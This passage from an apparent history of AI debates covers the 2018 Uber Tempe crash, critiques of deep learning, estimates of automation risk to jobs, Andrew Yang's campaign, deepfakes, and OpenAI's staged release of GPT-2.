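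The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By the end of the pause, the car could not stop in time within the braking limits Uber had set. In that situation the software would only sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, although hard braking could have reduced the force of the impact.

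Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the last time from six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The NTSB judged that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road, and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided it or made it less severe. But it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.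 She had completed the same route 73 times, and a few months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

Like the stories about biased software, the story of Herzberg's death had a named victim and a company at fault. It also made AI look incompetent. Hawking had written that the real risk was a very competent machine with the wrong goals, but Herzberg died because the software performed badly and people relied on it too much. Readers who learned that it could not tell a pedestrian from a vehicle might reasonably have found it harder to imagine AI outwitting humanity.

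Uber corrected these particular faults. In a simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. But engineers could not rely on fatal crashes to discover each rare situation that the software had to handle. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Two years later it sold the division to Aurora, the company Urmson ran.

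### Watson, deep learning and the fear of another winter

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then promoted it as an adviser to cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson project and had shelved it by early 2017. In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's treatment advice as "unsafe and incorrect". Doctors had trained Watson partly on invented patient cases.

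In January 2018, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, offered a general explanation for such failures. In *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), he listed ten limits of deep learning and argued that neural networks handle cases that fall between their training examples but fail on cases outside them.

His simplest evidence was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network answered 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so nothing in the training had shown the network that the last digit could be 1.

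Marcus thought much larger networks had the same fault. A program that had mastered the video game *Breakout* failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly, and adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 reading programs from 75% to 36%. This weakness would help explain why driverless cars struggled with rare situations. It accounts for only part of the Tempe crash, because Uber's engineers had chosen the one-second pause and the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

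Marcus also warned of another AI winter, a period when disappointed investors and governments abandon the field, as many did in the 1970s. If driverless cars fell short of their promise, he wrote, the whole field could suffer "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". He mentioned apocalyptic fears only in passing, as something that still seemed like science fiction.

Others shared his doubts. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likened his list to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on an earlier generation of AI. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) wrote that people now generally accepted that some technologies were less imminent than most had believed two years before. Coverage of AI in several large outlets had peaked in 2018, which fits a loss of enthusiasm. But the AI winter did not come, and the AI Index put corporate investment in AI at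 about $68 billion in 2020, 40% more than in 2019.

### Does slow progress on cars mean AGI is distant?

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, argued in May 2019 that self-driving cars should arrive no later than AGI, because a machine with all of a person's abilities could drive a car. He reasoned that if an enthusiast like Chris Urmson thought cars would take 30 to 50 years, AGI must be at least that far off. Brooks concluded that nobody could yet say anything sensible about the threat from AGI, and that climate change and other dangers were more pressing.

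Oren Etzioni, who had earlier criticised Bostrom, made a related argument in MIT Technology Review in 2020. He proposed watching for "canaries", capabilities that would warn that human-level AI was approaching. His examples included self-driving cars and AI doctors, according to the summary in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. He saw little cause for alarm because neither was close to arriving.

Brooks's first step is reasonable, but the dates don't follow from it. Urmson was forecasting how long companies would take to develop and introduce driverless cars. If someone built an AGI in 15 years without first solving driving, it could learn to drive, and driverless cars would arrive earlier than Urmson forecast. His dates are a minimum for AGI only if nobody builds one before then, which is what Brooks was trying to show.

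Urmson was also describing a gradual change on the roads, which depends on factories, laws and money as well as software. A reader commenting on Brooks's post quoted interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years. Brooks replied, correctly, that those would fall short of level 5, but a slow spread of cars is a poor measure of how fast AI research is moving.

AGI may not need to drive well, since the term refers to intellectual work. Christiano thought driving could be as hard to automate as science or engineering, because evolution has made humans exceptionally good at seeing and reacting quickly. A driver also has to make thousands of snap decisions with no chance to check them, whereas a programmer can test code before anyone uses it. A system that makes one serious mistake in a thousand attempts would be useless as a driver but could be a valuable researcher.

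The sceptics were right that a dependable product can come years after a convincing demonstration. Christiano agreed, but said this had tempered his forecasts only modestly. In 2023 he still gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have an economic effect comparable to cheap simulations of human experts.

General AI methods advanced during the same years even though driving remained unsolved, which also counts against inferring slow AI progress from the missed driverless car forecasts. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that learns which words in a passage are relevant to one another. In 2018 OpenAI and Google trained transformers on large amounts of text and then adapted each one to many language tasks. By early 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 was writing fluent paragraphs.

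Some of Marcus's examples soon became outdated. He had asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Within a few years large language models, which are deep neural networks, could answer them easily. Marcus had qualified his criticisms with the words "thus far", and many were accurate in 2018, but they were a poor guide to what larger networks would do.

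Etzioni's canaries have a related problem. They are useful as warnings only if they appear before the danger, and he gave little reason to expect self-driving cars before human-level AI. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more careful method, in which experts work out which capabilities are likely to lead to others before choosing which ones to monitor.

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis were open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026. That is more than Christiano's bet required, though the deadline had passed three years earlier. The business still depended on patient investors. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in one quarter on revenue of $372 million. The taxis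 remain level 4, so anyone who had decided to worry about AGI only after level 5 cars appeared would still be waiting, even though language models have long been in everyday use.

### Did the disappointment reduce concern about extinction?

There is little evidence that the crash that killed Herzberg convinced the public that advanced AI was far off. Three months later, the median respondent in Zhang and Dafoe's survey still thought that something close to AGI was slightly more likely than not to arrive by 2028. If the crash had changed people's minds, that estimate should have been much lower. People may have become more sceptical over the next two years, but no comparable survey shows it.

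Specialists' forecasts of AI progress were similar in 2016 and 2022. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in both years, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second, which took place before ChatGPT's release. Opinion could have dipped and recovered between the surveys, but the results don't suggest a lasting loss of confidence.

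The people who most openly cited the missed forecasts as a reason to doubt AI progress were already sceptics, so the delays strengthened their argument but did not change their minds. Etzioni had played down fears of a machine takeover in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* in 2016, when forecasts for driverless cars were near their most optimistic. Brooks had publicly doubted both driverless cars and AGI for more than two years before his 2019 post.

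The delays may also have hurt Musk's credibility on superintelligence, since he had made some of the worst forecasts about cars. Nobody measured whether people connected the two. Deseret News (2020) suggested in an opinion piece that Americans had forgotten the forecasts because by 2020 they had so many other serious problems on their minds.

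## Fear of losing jobs to robots and Andrew Yang's campaign

The forecasts of driverless cars by 2020 implied that truck drivers would soon be out of work. People had feared losing their jobs to machines long before AI existed, but in 2013 a widely quoted estimate put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation, and in 2017 Andrew Yang began running for president of the United States on the issue. No other worry about AI in these years got as far in electoral politics.

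### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In 2013 Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves, and analysed 702 occupations with about 138 million workers.

For their 2013 paper "The Future of Employment," Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to choose 70 occupations they felt sure they could classify. They marked an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. Surgeons got a 0 and data entry clerks got a 1.

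To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne identified three things machines were still bad at: handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on understanding other people. They took O*NET's ratings of each occupation on nine related qualities, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical model to predict the 70 marks from them. The model gave every occupation a score, f, and converted it into a probability of automation, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so that a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3.9 means 98%. They counted everyone in an occupation as at high risk if its probability was above 70%.

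When the researchers trained the model on half of their marks, it predicted the other half well. This shows that the marks followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. The model's results also differed from some of the marks. For example, the researchers had marked waiters as impossible to automate fully, but the model gave them a 94% risk, which put more than two million people in the high-risk group.

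Frey and Osborne gave the timescale as "perhaps a decade or two" and did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. People who repeated the figure were often less careful. GZERO Media introduced a television interview with Yang by citing estimates that nearly half of American occupations were at risk within 20 years.

### How the OECD study reached 9%

Machines usually take over particular tasks, and two people with the same job title may do quite different ones. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) therefore estimated the risk for each worker separately, using an international survey in which people described their own work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, commissioned the study.

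Arntz and colleagues matched each American in the survey to the automation probabilities that Frey and Osborne had calculated for occupations. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each person received several possible values. A regression estimated how these values depended on a worker's tasks, education and other characteristics, and predicted a risk for each person. The researchers then gave more weight to the values closest to the prediction and reran the regression, repeating both steps until the weights stopped changing. Only 9% of American workers had a predicted risk of 70% or more.

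The two methods handled bookkeeping clerks differently. Nobody had labelled this occupation by hand, so Frey and Osborne's model estimated its risk from its nine ratings, at 98%. All bookkeeping clerks therefore counted toward the 47%. In the OECD study, a clerk who entered invoices alone would probably get a high risk estimate, and one who spent the day with clients would get a lower one. Arntz and colleagues illustrated this with another survey, in which only 24% of bookkeeping clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The same was true of 4% of retail salespeople, whose risk Frey and Osborne had put at 92%. These survey figures are not the OECD model's risk estimates for the two occupations.

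The lower estimate is more realistic about how people work, but it is not an independent check because it still depends on the 70 original marks. Talking to colleagues also doesn't make a job safe if the conversations are about work that software could do. Finally, a regression's predictions tend to be closer to the average than the original figures, so fewer workers would exceed a fixed 70% threshold even if the typical risk had not changed.

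Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment because, as Arntz and colleagues pointed out, companies adopt new technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs. By 2026 mass unemployment had not arrived. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put unemployment at 4.0%. Frey and Osborne had estimated the probability of automation at 79% for truck drivers and 4% for software developers, but in 2026 people still drove most trucks, while Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 90% of the company's code.

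### What Americans expected and what robots had done

Americans were worried about automation, but most workers didn't expect it to take over their own jobs. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reported a Pew survey of 4,135 adults from May 2017. Asked to imagine robots and computers doing many of the jobs that people do now, 72% were worried and 33% were enthusiastic (some were both). About three-quarters expected that inequality would become much worse. But only 30% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would do most of their own job within their lifetimes, and only 2% of adults had ever lost a job to a machine or program.

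The worry may not have been very salient, since job losses later came last in Gallup and the Knight Foundation's survey of technology concerns.

The best evidence of what automation had already done came from industrial robots, which weld, paint and assemble goods in factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They counted an area as more exposed if many of its people had worked in industries that later adopted a lot of robots, such as car manufacturing. An American slump in one industry might have caused both job losses and a switch to robots, so they measured each industry's adoption using European data. The most exposed areas had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the later differences.

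The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over the period. In an area with that increase, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77%, compared with an area with no exposure. People elsewhere gained from cheaper goods, so the estimated national effect was smaller, at 0.2 points for employment (about 400,000 jobs) and 0.42% for wages. The national figures rest on more assumptions than the local ones. In a first version, from 2017, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment.

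A loss of 400,000 jobs is painful for the towns concerned but is only about 0.3% of American employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that the effect could grow, because there were still few robots. Their results apply less to AI, since a welding robot repeats programmed movements and does nothing like a bookkeeper's work.

### Yang's campaign

Andrew Yang, a New York entrepreneur, had founded Venture for America, a non-profit that helped graduates start companies in cities such as Detroit and Cleveland. He registered as a Democratic candidate in November 2017. According to WNYC's *Why We Need a Universal Basic Income (and How It Would Work)*, he had come to believe that Donald Trump won because the country had "automated away" jobs in Ohio, Pennsylvania and similar states.

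In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2018), Yang called automation a much bigger cause of lost jobs than globalisation, and the interviewer cited his figure that automation accounted for 80% of lost manufacturing jobs. Yang agreed that most of the machines responsible were equipment such as large stationary cranes, rather than robots that walk and talk.

Yang expected office and service workers to be next. According to the text in his launch video, transcribed in Democracy in Action's *Announcement Video* (2018), 46.2 million Americans "will lose their jobs", a much stronger claim than Frey and Osborne had made. He also thought that self-driving vehicles alone would cause "riots in the street", as quoted in Reason's *Put 'Humanity First,' Demands 2020 Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang*.

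Yang's answer was a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. His plan, which he called the Freedom Dividend, would have given every adult citizen $1,000 a month. With roughly 230 million adult citizens, it would have cost nearly $2.8 trillion a year before any savings. He would have paid for it partly with a value-added tax, which companies pay on the value they add at each stage of production, and by letting people choose between the payment and some existing benefits.

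A basic income would help people who lost jobs to automation without the government having to work out whether a machine, a foreign competitor or a bad manager was responsible. But the $12,000 a year Yang proposed was little more than a quarter of a typical truck driver's pay, so it would have made losing a job easier without replacing the wage.

In March 2018, Quartz reported that Yang had raised about $130,000. He became much better known after appearing on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2019, and small donations followed. He qualified for all six Democratic debates that year, outlasting several senators and governors, and raised $16.5 million in the last three months of 2019. His national support mostly stayed between 2% and 5%.

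In the Iowa caucuses on 3 February 2020, about 5% of voters chose Yang at first. At most local meetings, a candidate needed at least 15% support, and supporters of anyone below that had to combine with another group or drop out of the count. Yang's final share was 1%. He won 2.8% in the New Hampshire primary on 11 February and ended his campaign that night.

### Trade, productivity and low unemployment

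Economists had three main objections to Yang's account. The first was that he underestimated the effect of trade. At a debate in Ohio in October 2019, his rival Elizabeth Warren also blamed trade policy for most of the lost jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work partly supports this view, because they calculated that competition from Chinese imports had reduced local employment about 2.5 times as much as robots had.

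That comparison isn't conclusive, because they counted only industrial robots. Their definition excludes cranes, which were Yang's example. But they also examined other machinery and computers, and found no negative effect on employment or wages, so it is hard to derive Yang's 80% from their results.

The second objection was that productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, was growing too slowly for automation to be rapid. If machines took over a tenth of all work and output stayed the same, productivity would rise by 11%. But American productivity had grown only about half as fast since the mid-2000s as in the decade before. The economist Paul Krugman made this argument in the New York Times in October 2019 and urged Democrats not to let automation distract them.

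Unemployment was also at a 50-year low of 3.5% that autumn. Yang replied that the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. His launch video had counted 16.9 million Americans as out of work, compared with about 6.7 million in the official figures. He was right about the omission, but many of the people the rate leaves out had retired or were studying. Among people aged 25 to 54, the share with jobs had recovered to about 80%, roughly its level before the 2008 recession.

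These objections are strong evidence against the idea that a wave of automation was already under way nationwide. They are weaker against Yang's description of particular cities, since a former factory town can do badly while national unemployment is low. They also don't rule out a future wave, which his $1,000 a month was mainly meant to address.

### Why jobs had a candidate

Yang could point to places that automation had already damaged, while people who warned about superintelligence had no such examples. He told Inverse he was frustrated when people called automation speculative, because it was as real in Cleveland or Detroit as a melting glacier in Alaska. Several of the places he talked about were also in states that had decided the 2016 election.

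Automation also gave Democrats an explanation of Trump's victory that did not blame immigrants or foreign countries. The Council on Foreign Relations described an argument that Democrats should emphasise automation's effects on work as a counterpoint to "America-first rhetoric". Yang's proposed remedy of $1,000 a month was also easy to understand, because any voter could work out what it would mean for their household.

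A guaranteed income suited a Democratic primary better than a general election. In the Pew survey, 77% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, counting people who leaned toward each party, favoured one if machines took over many jobs. Majorities in both parties supported limiting how many jobs a business could automate.

Hillary Clinton's experience suggests that politicians saw talking about AI's wider dangers as a political risk. A commenter on *Is that tweet the only (public) evidence that Andrew Yang understands/cares about x-risk?* quoted a passage from her 2017 book in which she recalled returning from each campaign visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. In 2018, WRAL TechWire described Yang as the one Democrat focused on "the robot apocalypse," meaning mass unemployment.

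Yang's candidacy doesn't show that job loss was voters' main worry about AI. Few Democrats voted for him, though many may have shared his concern but preferred a more experienced candidate. His support grew in 2019, when newspapers were publishing fewer critical stories about job automation, so it probably came more from his podcast and debate appearances than from a general rise in alarm about automation.

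### What Yang said about extinction

Yang occasionally talked about extinction. In a Reddit Q&A in March 2018, he put jobs first and then named AI that "runs amok" as one of the few real threats to the whole species. He added that an expert had compared AI to "nuclear weapons, but worse", because poor countries and rogue actors could use it. That danger, like the one in *Slaughterbots*, comes from people misusing AI.

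His campaign website, Yang2020, went further. Its *Department of Technology* page warned that, if Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were to be believed, technology could "destroy humanity". Yang proposed a government department, based in Silicon Valley and focused at first on AI, to monitor new technology and prevent threats to humanity from developing without oversight. This was close to the public body Musk had asked for, and Musk endorsed Yang in August 2019. But the page did not specify what an AI company would have to do or what the department could forbid.

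Yang's Freedom Dividend might have helped with the mass unemployment that Bostrom had also feared, but it would have done nothing to stop a superintelligence with the wrong goal.

Some people who worried about extinction considered funding Yang anyway. *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?* was a 2019 discussion on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. One writer argued that a president who understood the risk would be valuable. Others answered that nobody yet had useful policies to give a president. They also feared that voters would come to see AI alignment as a Democratic cause, tied to a claim about jobs that might be wrong. One commenter thought voters were unlikely to see it that way, because Yang had acknowledged the risk only modestly and hadn't campaigned strongly on it.

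80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers existential risk especially important, interviewed Yang on its podcast after the campaign. It listed existential risk and extreme AI scenarios among the subjects he had not commented on before.

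## Deepfakes and the withheld release of GPT-2, 2018 to 2019

While Yang was warning voters about automation, Congress took up the worry that AI would fill the internet with convincing fakes. New programs could put one person's face on another's body in a video, and in February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write plausible news stories. Fake news had been a scandal since the 2016 election, and the press mostly treated both inventions as new ways to make it.

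### How face-swapping works

The programs that made the first deepfakes combined two kinds of neural network. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a fairly short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into a picture. To put an actress's face on a performer in an existing video, someone collects hundreds of pictures of each woman and trains one encoder on both sets, with a separate decoder for each woman. During training, the program encodes a picture of the actress, rebuilds it with her decoder, compares the result with the original and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. It does the same with pictures of the performer, using the performer's decoder.

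Because both decoders share an encoder, the numbers it produces come to represent what any face has, such as expression, head tilt and the direction of light. Each decoder learns to add one person's features. To make the swap, the program encodes each frame that shows the performer and rebuilds it with the actress's decoder. This produces the actress's face with the performer's expression, which the program then blends into the frame.

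Making a deepfake requires no artistic skill, only enough pictures of the target. Most tools needed about 250, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, and anyone could find that many pictures of a film star.

Photographs of people who do not exist usually came from a different method, the generative adversarial network. One network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and training them against each other improves both.

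### From Reddit to Congress

The term "deepfake" came from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who opened a forum on 2 November 2017 for pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Reddit closed it the following February. By then the face-swapping code was freely available online, and other programmers kept improving it.

The best-known political deepfake of the period was made as a public warning. In April 2018 BuzzFeed and the film director Jordan Peele released a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Peele imitated Obama's voice, and software matched Obama's mouth to the words. Within a minute, Peele appeared beside the fake Obama, and the two warned viewers to be careful about what they trusted online.

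The political video that did mislead people was made without AI. In May 2019 someone slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, so that she seemed to slur her words. A copy on one Facebook page got more than 2.2 million views in 48 hours, and commenters called her drunk. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness had coined the word "shallowfake" for videos that people make with ordinary editing tools or present out of context.

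Three weeks later, on 13 June, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes and national security. Its chairman, Adam Schiff, wanted social media companies to prepare for deepfakes before the 2020 election. The law professor Danielle Citron testified about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose enemies had spread a fake sex video of her. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, testified about fake text as well as fake video.

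### What people used deepfakes for

The first systematic count supported Citron's emphasis more than Schiff's. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 84% more than seven months earlier. Of the 14,678 videos, 96% were pornographic, and 13,254 were on nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography. On the five such sites the researchers studied closely, every person shown was a woman, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers.

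About 620 of the videos were not pornographic. Politicians made up 12% of the people in the videos on the main YouTube deepfake channels. If that share held for all 620, about 75 showed a politician, or one in 200 of all the deepfake videos counted, including the pornographic ones.

The true share may have been somewhat higher. A YouTube search for "deepfake" returned mostly news reports about deepfakes, so Ajder and colleagues counted only channels that specialised in making them. They would have missed a one-off political fake on an ordinary channel or in a private message. But the researchers worked for Deeptrace, which sold detection software and stood to gain from reporting many political fakes, so it is more convincing that they did not find many.

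Henry Ajder complained to Tech Times (2019) that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" while deepfake pornography was already harming many women. That June, a program called DeepNude had gone on sale for $50. It turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes but did not work on men, because its makers had trained it only on women. They withdrew it within days, after a critical article brought in more visitors than their servers could handle, but other people kept distributing copies.

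Deepfakes also did political damage by giving people a reason to doubt real videos. At the end of 2018 the government of Gabon released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months. He looked odd, and some opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempting a coup cited his appearance as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said he had suffered a stroke. In Malaysia in June 2019, a minister's supporters dismissed a sex video as a deepfake, but experts found no sign that it had been manipulated.

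### The 2020 election

Paul Scharre, who had doubted that governments would mass-produce the drones in *Slaughterbots*, was more worried about deepfakes. He told Deeptrace it was "only a matter of time" before someone used them to try to manipulate an election. In October 2019, California banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates close to an election, and Facebook adopted its own ban the following January.

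No deepfake video is known to have deceived large numbers of American voters in 2020. Misleading videos did spread, but most were shallowfakes like the one of Pelosi. One cut a sentence short so that Joe Biden seemed to endorse Trump. The main deceptive use of AI was to generate portraits, such as the face of an invented Swiss investigator credited with a dossier attacking Biden's son. An American campaign group also made deepfake advertisements featuring Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un, but told viewers that the videos were fake.

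The new rules may have discouraged some people. A simpler explanation is that a deepfake took days of work, while cutting a sentence in half took minutes and worked well enough. Scharre had given no date for his prediction, and later events supported him. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

### What GPT-2 was

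GPT-2 was a language model, a program that takes a passage of text and gives every possible next word a probability. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. At each point in a page, the program predicted the next word, and training adjusted its 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the word that actually came next more likely. To write, the program chose one of the likeliest words, added it to the passage and repeated the process with the longer passage. (It worked with pieces of words as well as whole ones.)

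To avoid junk, OpenAI trained GPT-2 only on pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points from other users. Those pages contained questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so GPT-2 learned something about answering and summarising by learning to predict the text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 got 70.7% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

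GPT-2's writing was fluent but unreliable. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a named biologist and a history of the discovery, but gave the unicorns four horns. That sample took ten attempts. In other samples, GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable.

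### Why OpenAI withheld it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the web pages it was trained on. Researchers in the field usually shared their code, data and models. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam.

OpenAI's staff had deepfakes in mind. According to a Verge article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Clark compared GPT-2 to the face-swapping code, which people used to make pornography once it was public, and his colleague Miles Brundage called full release "irreversible". DeepNude later became an example of this problem when its makers wanted to recall it but could not.

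OpenAI acknowledged that others could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped few would do so quickly, giving people time to study how to detect machine-written text and to agree on when researchers should withhold their work. Biologists and computer security experts already debated when to withhold theirs. The company called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

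Withholding GPT-2 did not fit well with the practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and publishes the details once the maker has had time to fix it. The American digital-rights group EFF objected that fake news has no maker who can issue a fix, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing. OpenAI responded to the second objection in May by adopting a staged release, in which it published progressively larger versions and watched for misuse after each one.

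### The staged release and the credibility tests

OpenAI gave the unreleased versions of GPT-2 to a few universities for testing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested stories that a person had picked from the model's better outputs. In one group of readers, 72% found these stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

A second experiment used no human editor. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes the results. Each version of GPT-2 continued the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and software removed advertisements and other extraneous text. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10.

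| Public release in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest versions could have been due to chance. No reader suggested a machine had written the story, though some suspected fake news and many could not follow it. One story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. One reader said a story sounded like something Trump would let happen, while another doubted a story because Trump would have "done something crazy".

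These results show that people could mistake GPT-2's text for journalism, but not that the text would change what anyone believed. All the stories in the second test were about one ship, and people paid to read a story in a survey may be more or less careful than people scrolling through a feed.

OpenAI treated the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is sound for a single step, but with small enough steps it can justify almost any release, because the company will always have just published a model nearly as good.

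OpenAI built a detector that was right about 95% of the time on a test in which half the passages were fake, but automatic detection would work less well where fakes were rare. Suppose a website checked a million articles, of which 1,000 were fake, with a detector that was 95% accurate on both kinds. It would catch 950 fakes but also flag 49,950 genuine articles, so about 98% of the articles it flagged would be genuine. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

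Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, another of OpenAI's partners, showed that after further training on extremist writing, GPT-2 produced consistent propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. But when OpenAI's staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, they found some discussion of it and almost no attempts. The discussion had declined by May, and they thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted much of it. They could not see what governments were doing, although they knew several had experimented with language models.

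On 5 November OpenAI released the full model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

### Outsiders build their own

By then the full model was no longer unique. As of August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that month the chip company Nvidia announced a similar model more than five times as large.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later became known for warning about extinction, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and planned to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His version was weaker than OpenAI's, but he wrote in *Addendum* that releasing it would still undermine his message about caution. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $50,000 of free cloud computing to train their own version, which they published partly to show that it could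 be done.

Cohen thought that large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output, and that withholding GPT-2 had therefore delayed defences more than copies. But Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on a different model, which Facebook had already published, spotted GPT-2's output better than a detector of similar size based on GPT-2. Researchers still needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train a detector, but OpenAI had published a large collection of them in May without releasing the full model.

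### A publicity stunt or a rehearsal

Many academics thought OpenAI wanted attention. Anima Anandkumar, who directed research at Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and obstructing science. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called withholding the model a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because it made good work look even more impressive and stopped anyone from checking it. Lawfare reported that others suggested the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Yann LeCun, who had mocked the fear of runaway machines in 2015, asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news.

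The critics had some evidence. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they all published at once. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, pointed out that reporters had been able to try the full model, but no researcher he knew of had. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) noted that publicity could bring a non-profit more donations. A month after the announcement, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to attract investors, who would also have seen the headlines.

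Publicity was probably not OpenAI's only motive. It had its headlines by 15 February, but spent the next nine months negotiating legal agreements with universities, monitoring forums and publishing results, some of them unflattering. OpenAI may well have been worried and also enjoyed the attention, and Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, allowed for both in a scathing post carried by Zeus News. His stronger objection was that GPT-2 was ordinary work that dozens of laboratories could have produced within a month or two, so withholding one copy achieved nothing.

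In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Clark answered that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. He said none existed, so OpenAI was creating one. His argument did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, since it makes sense to practice on something fairly harmless, where a mistake does little damage.

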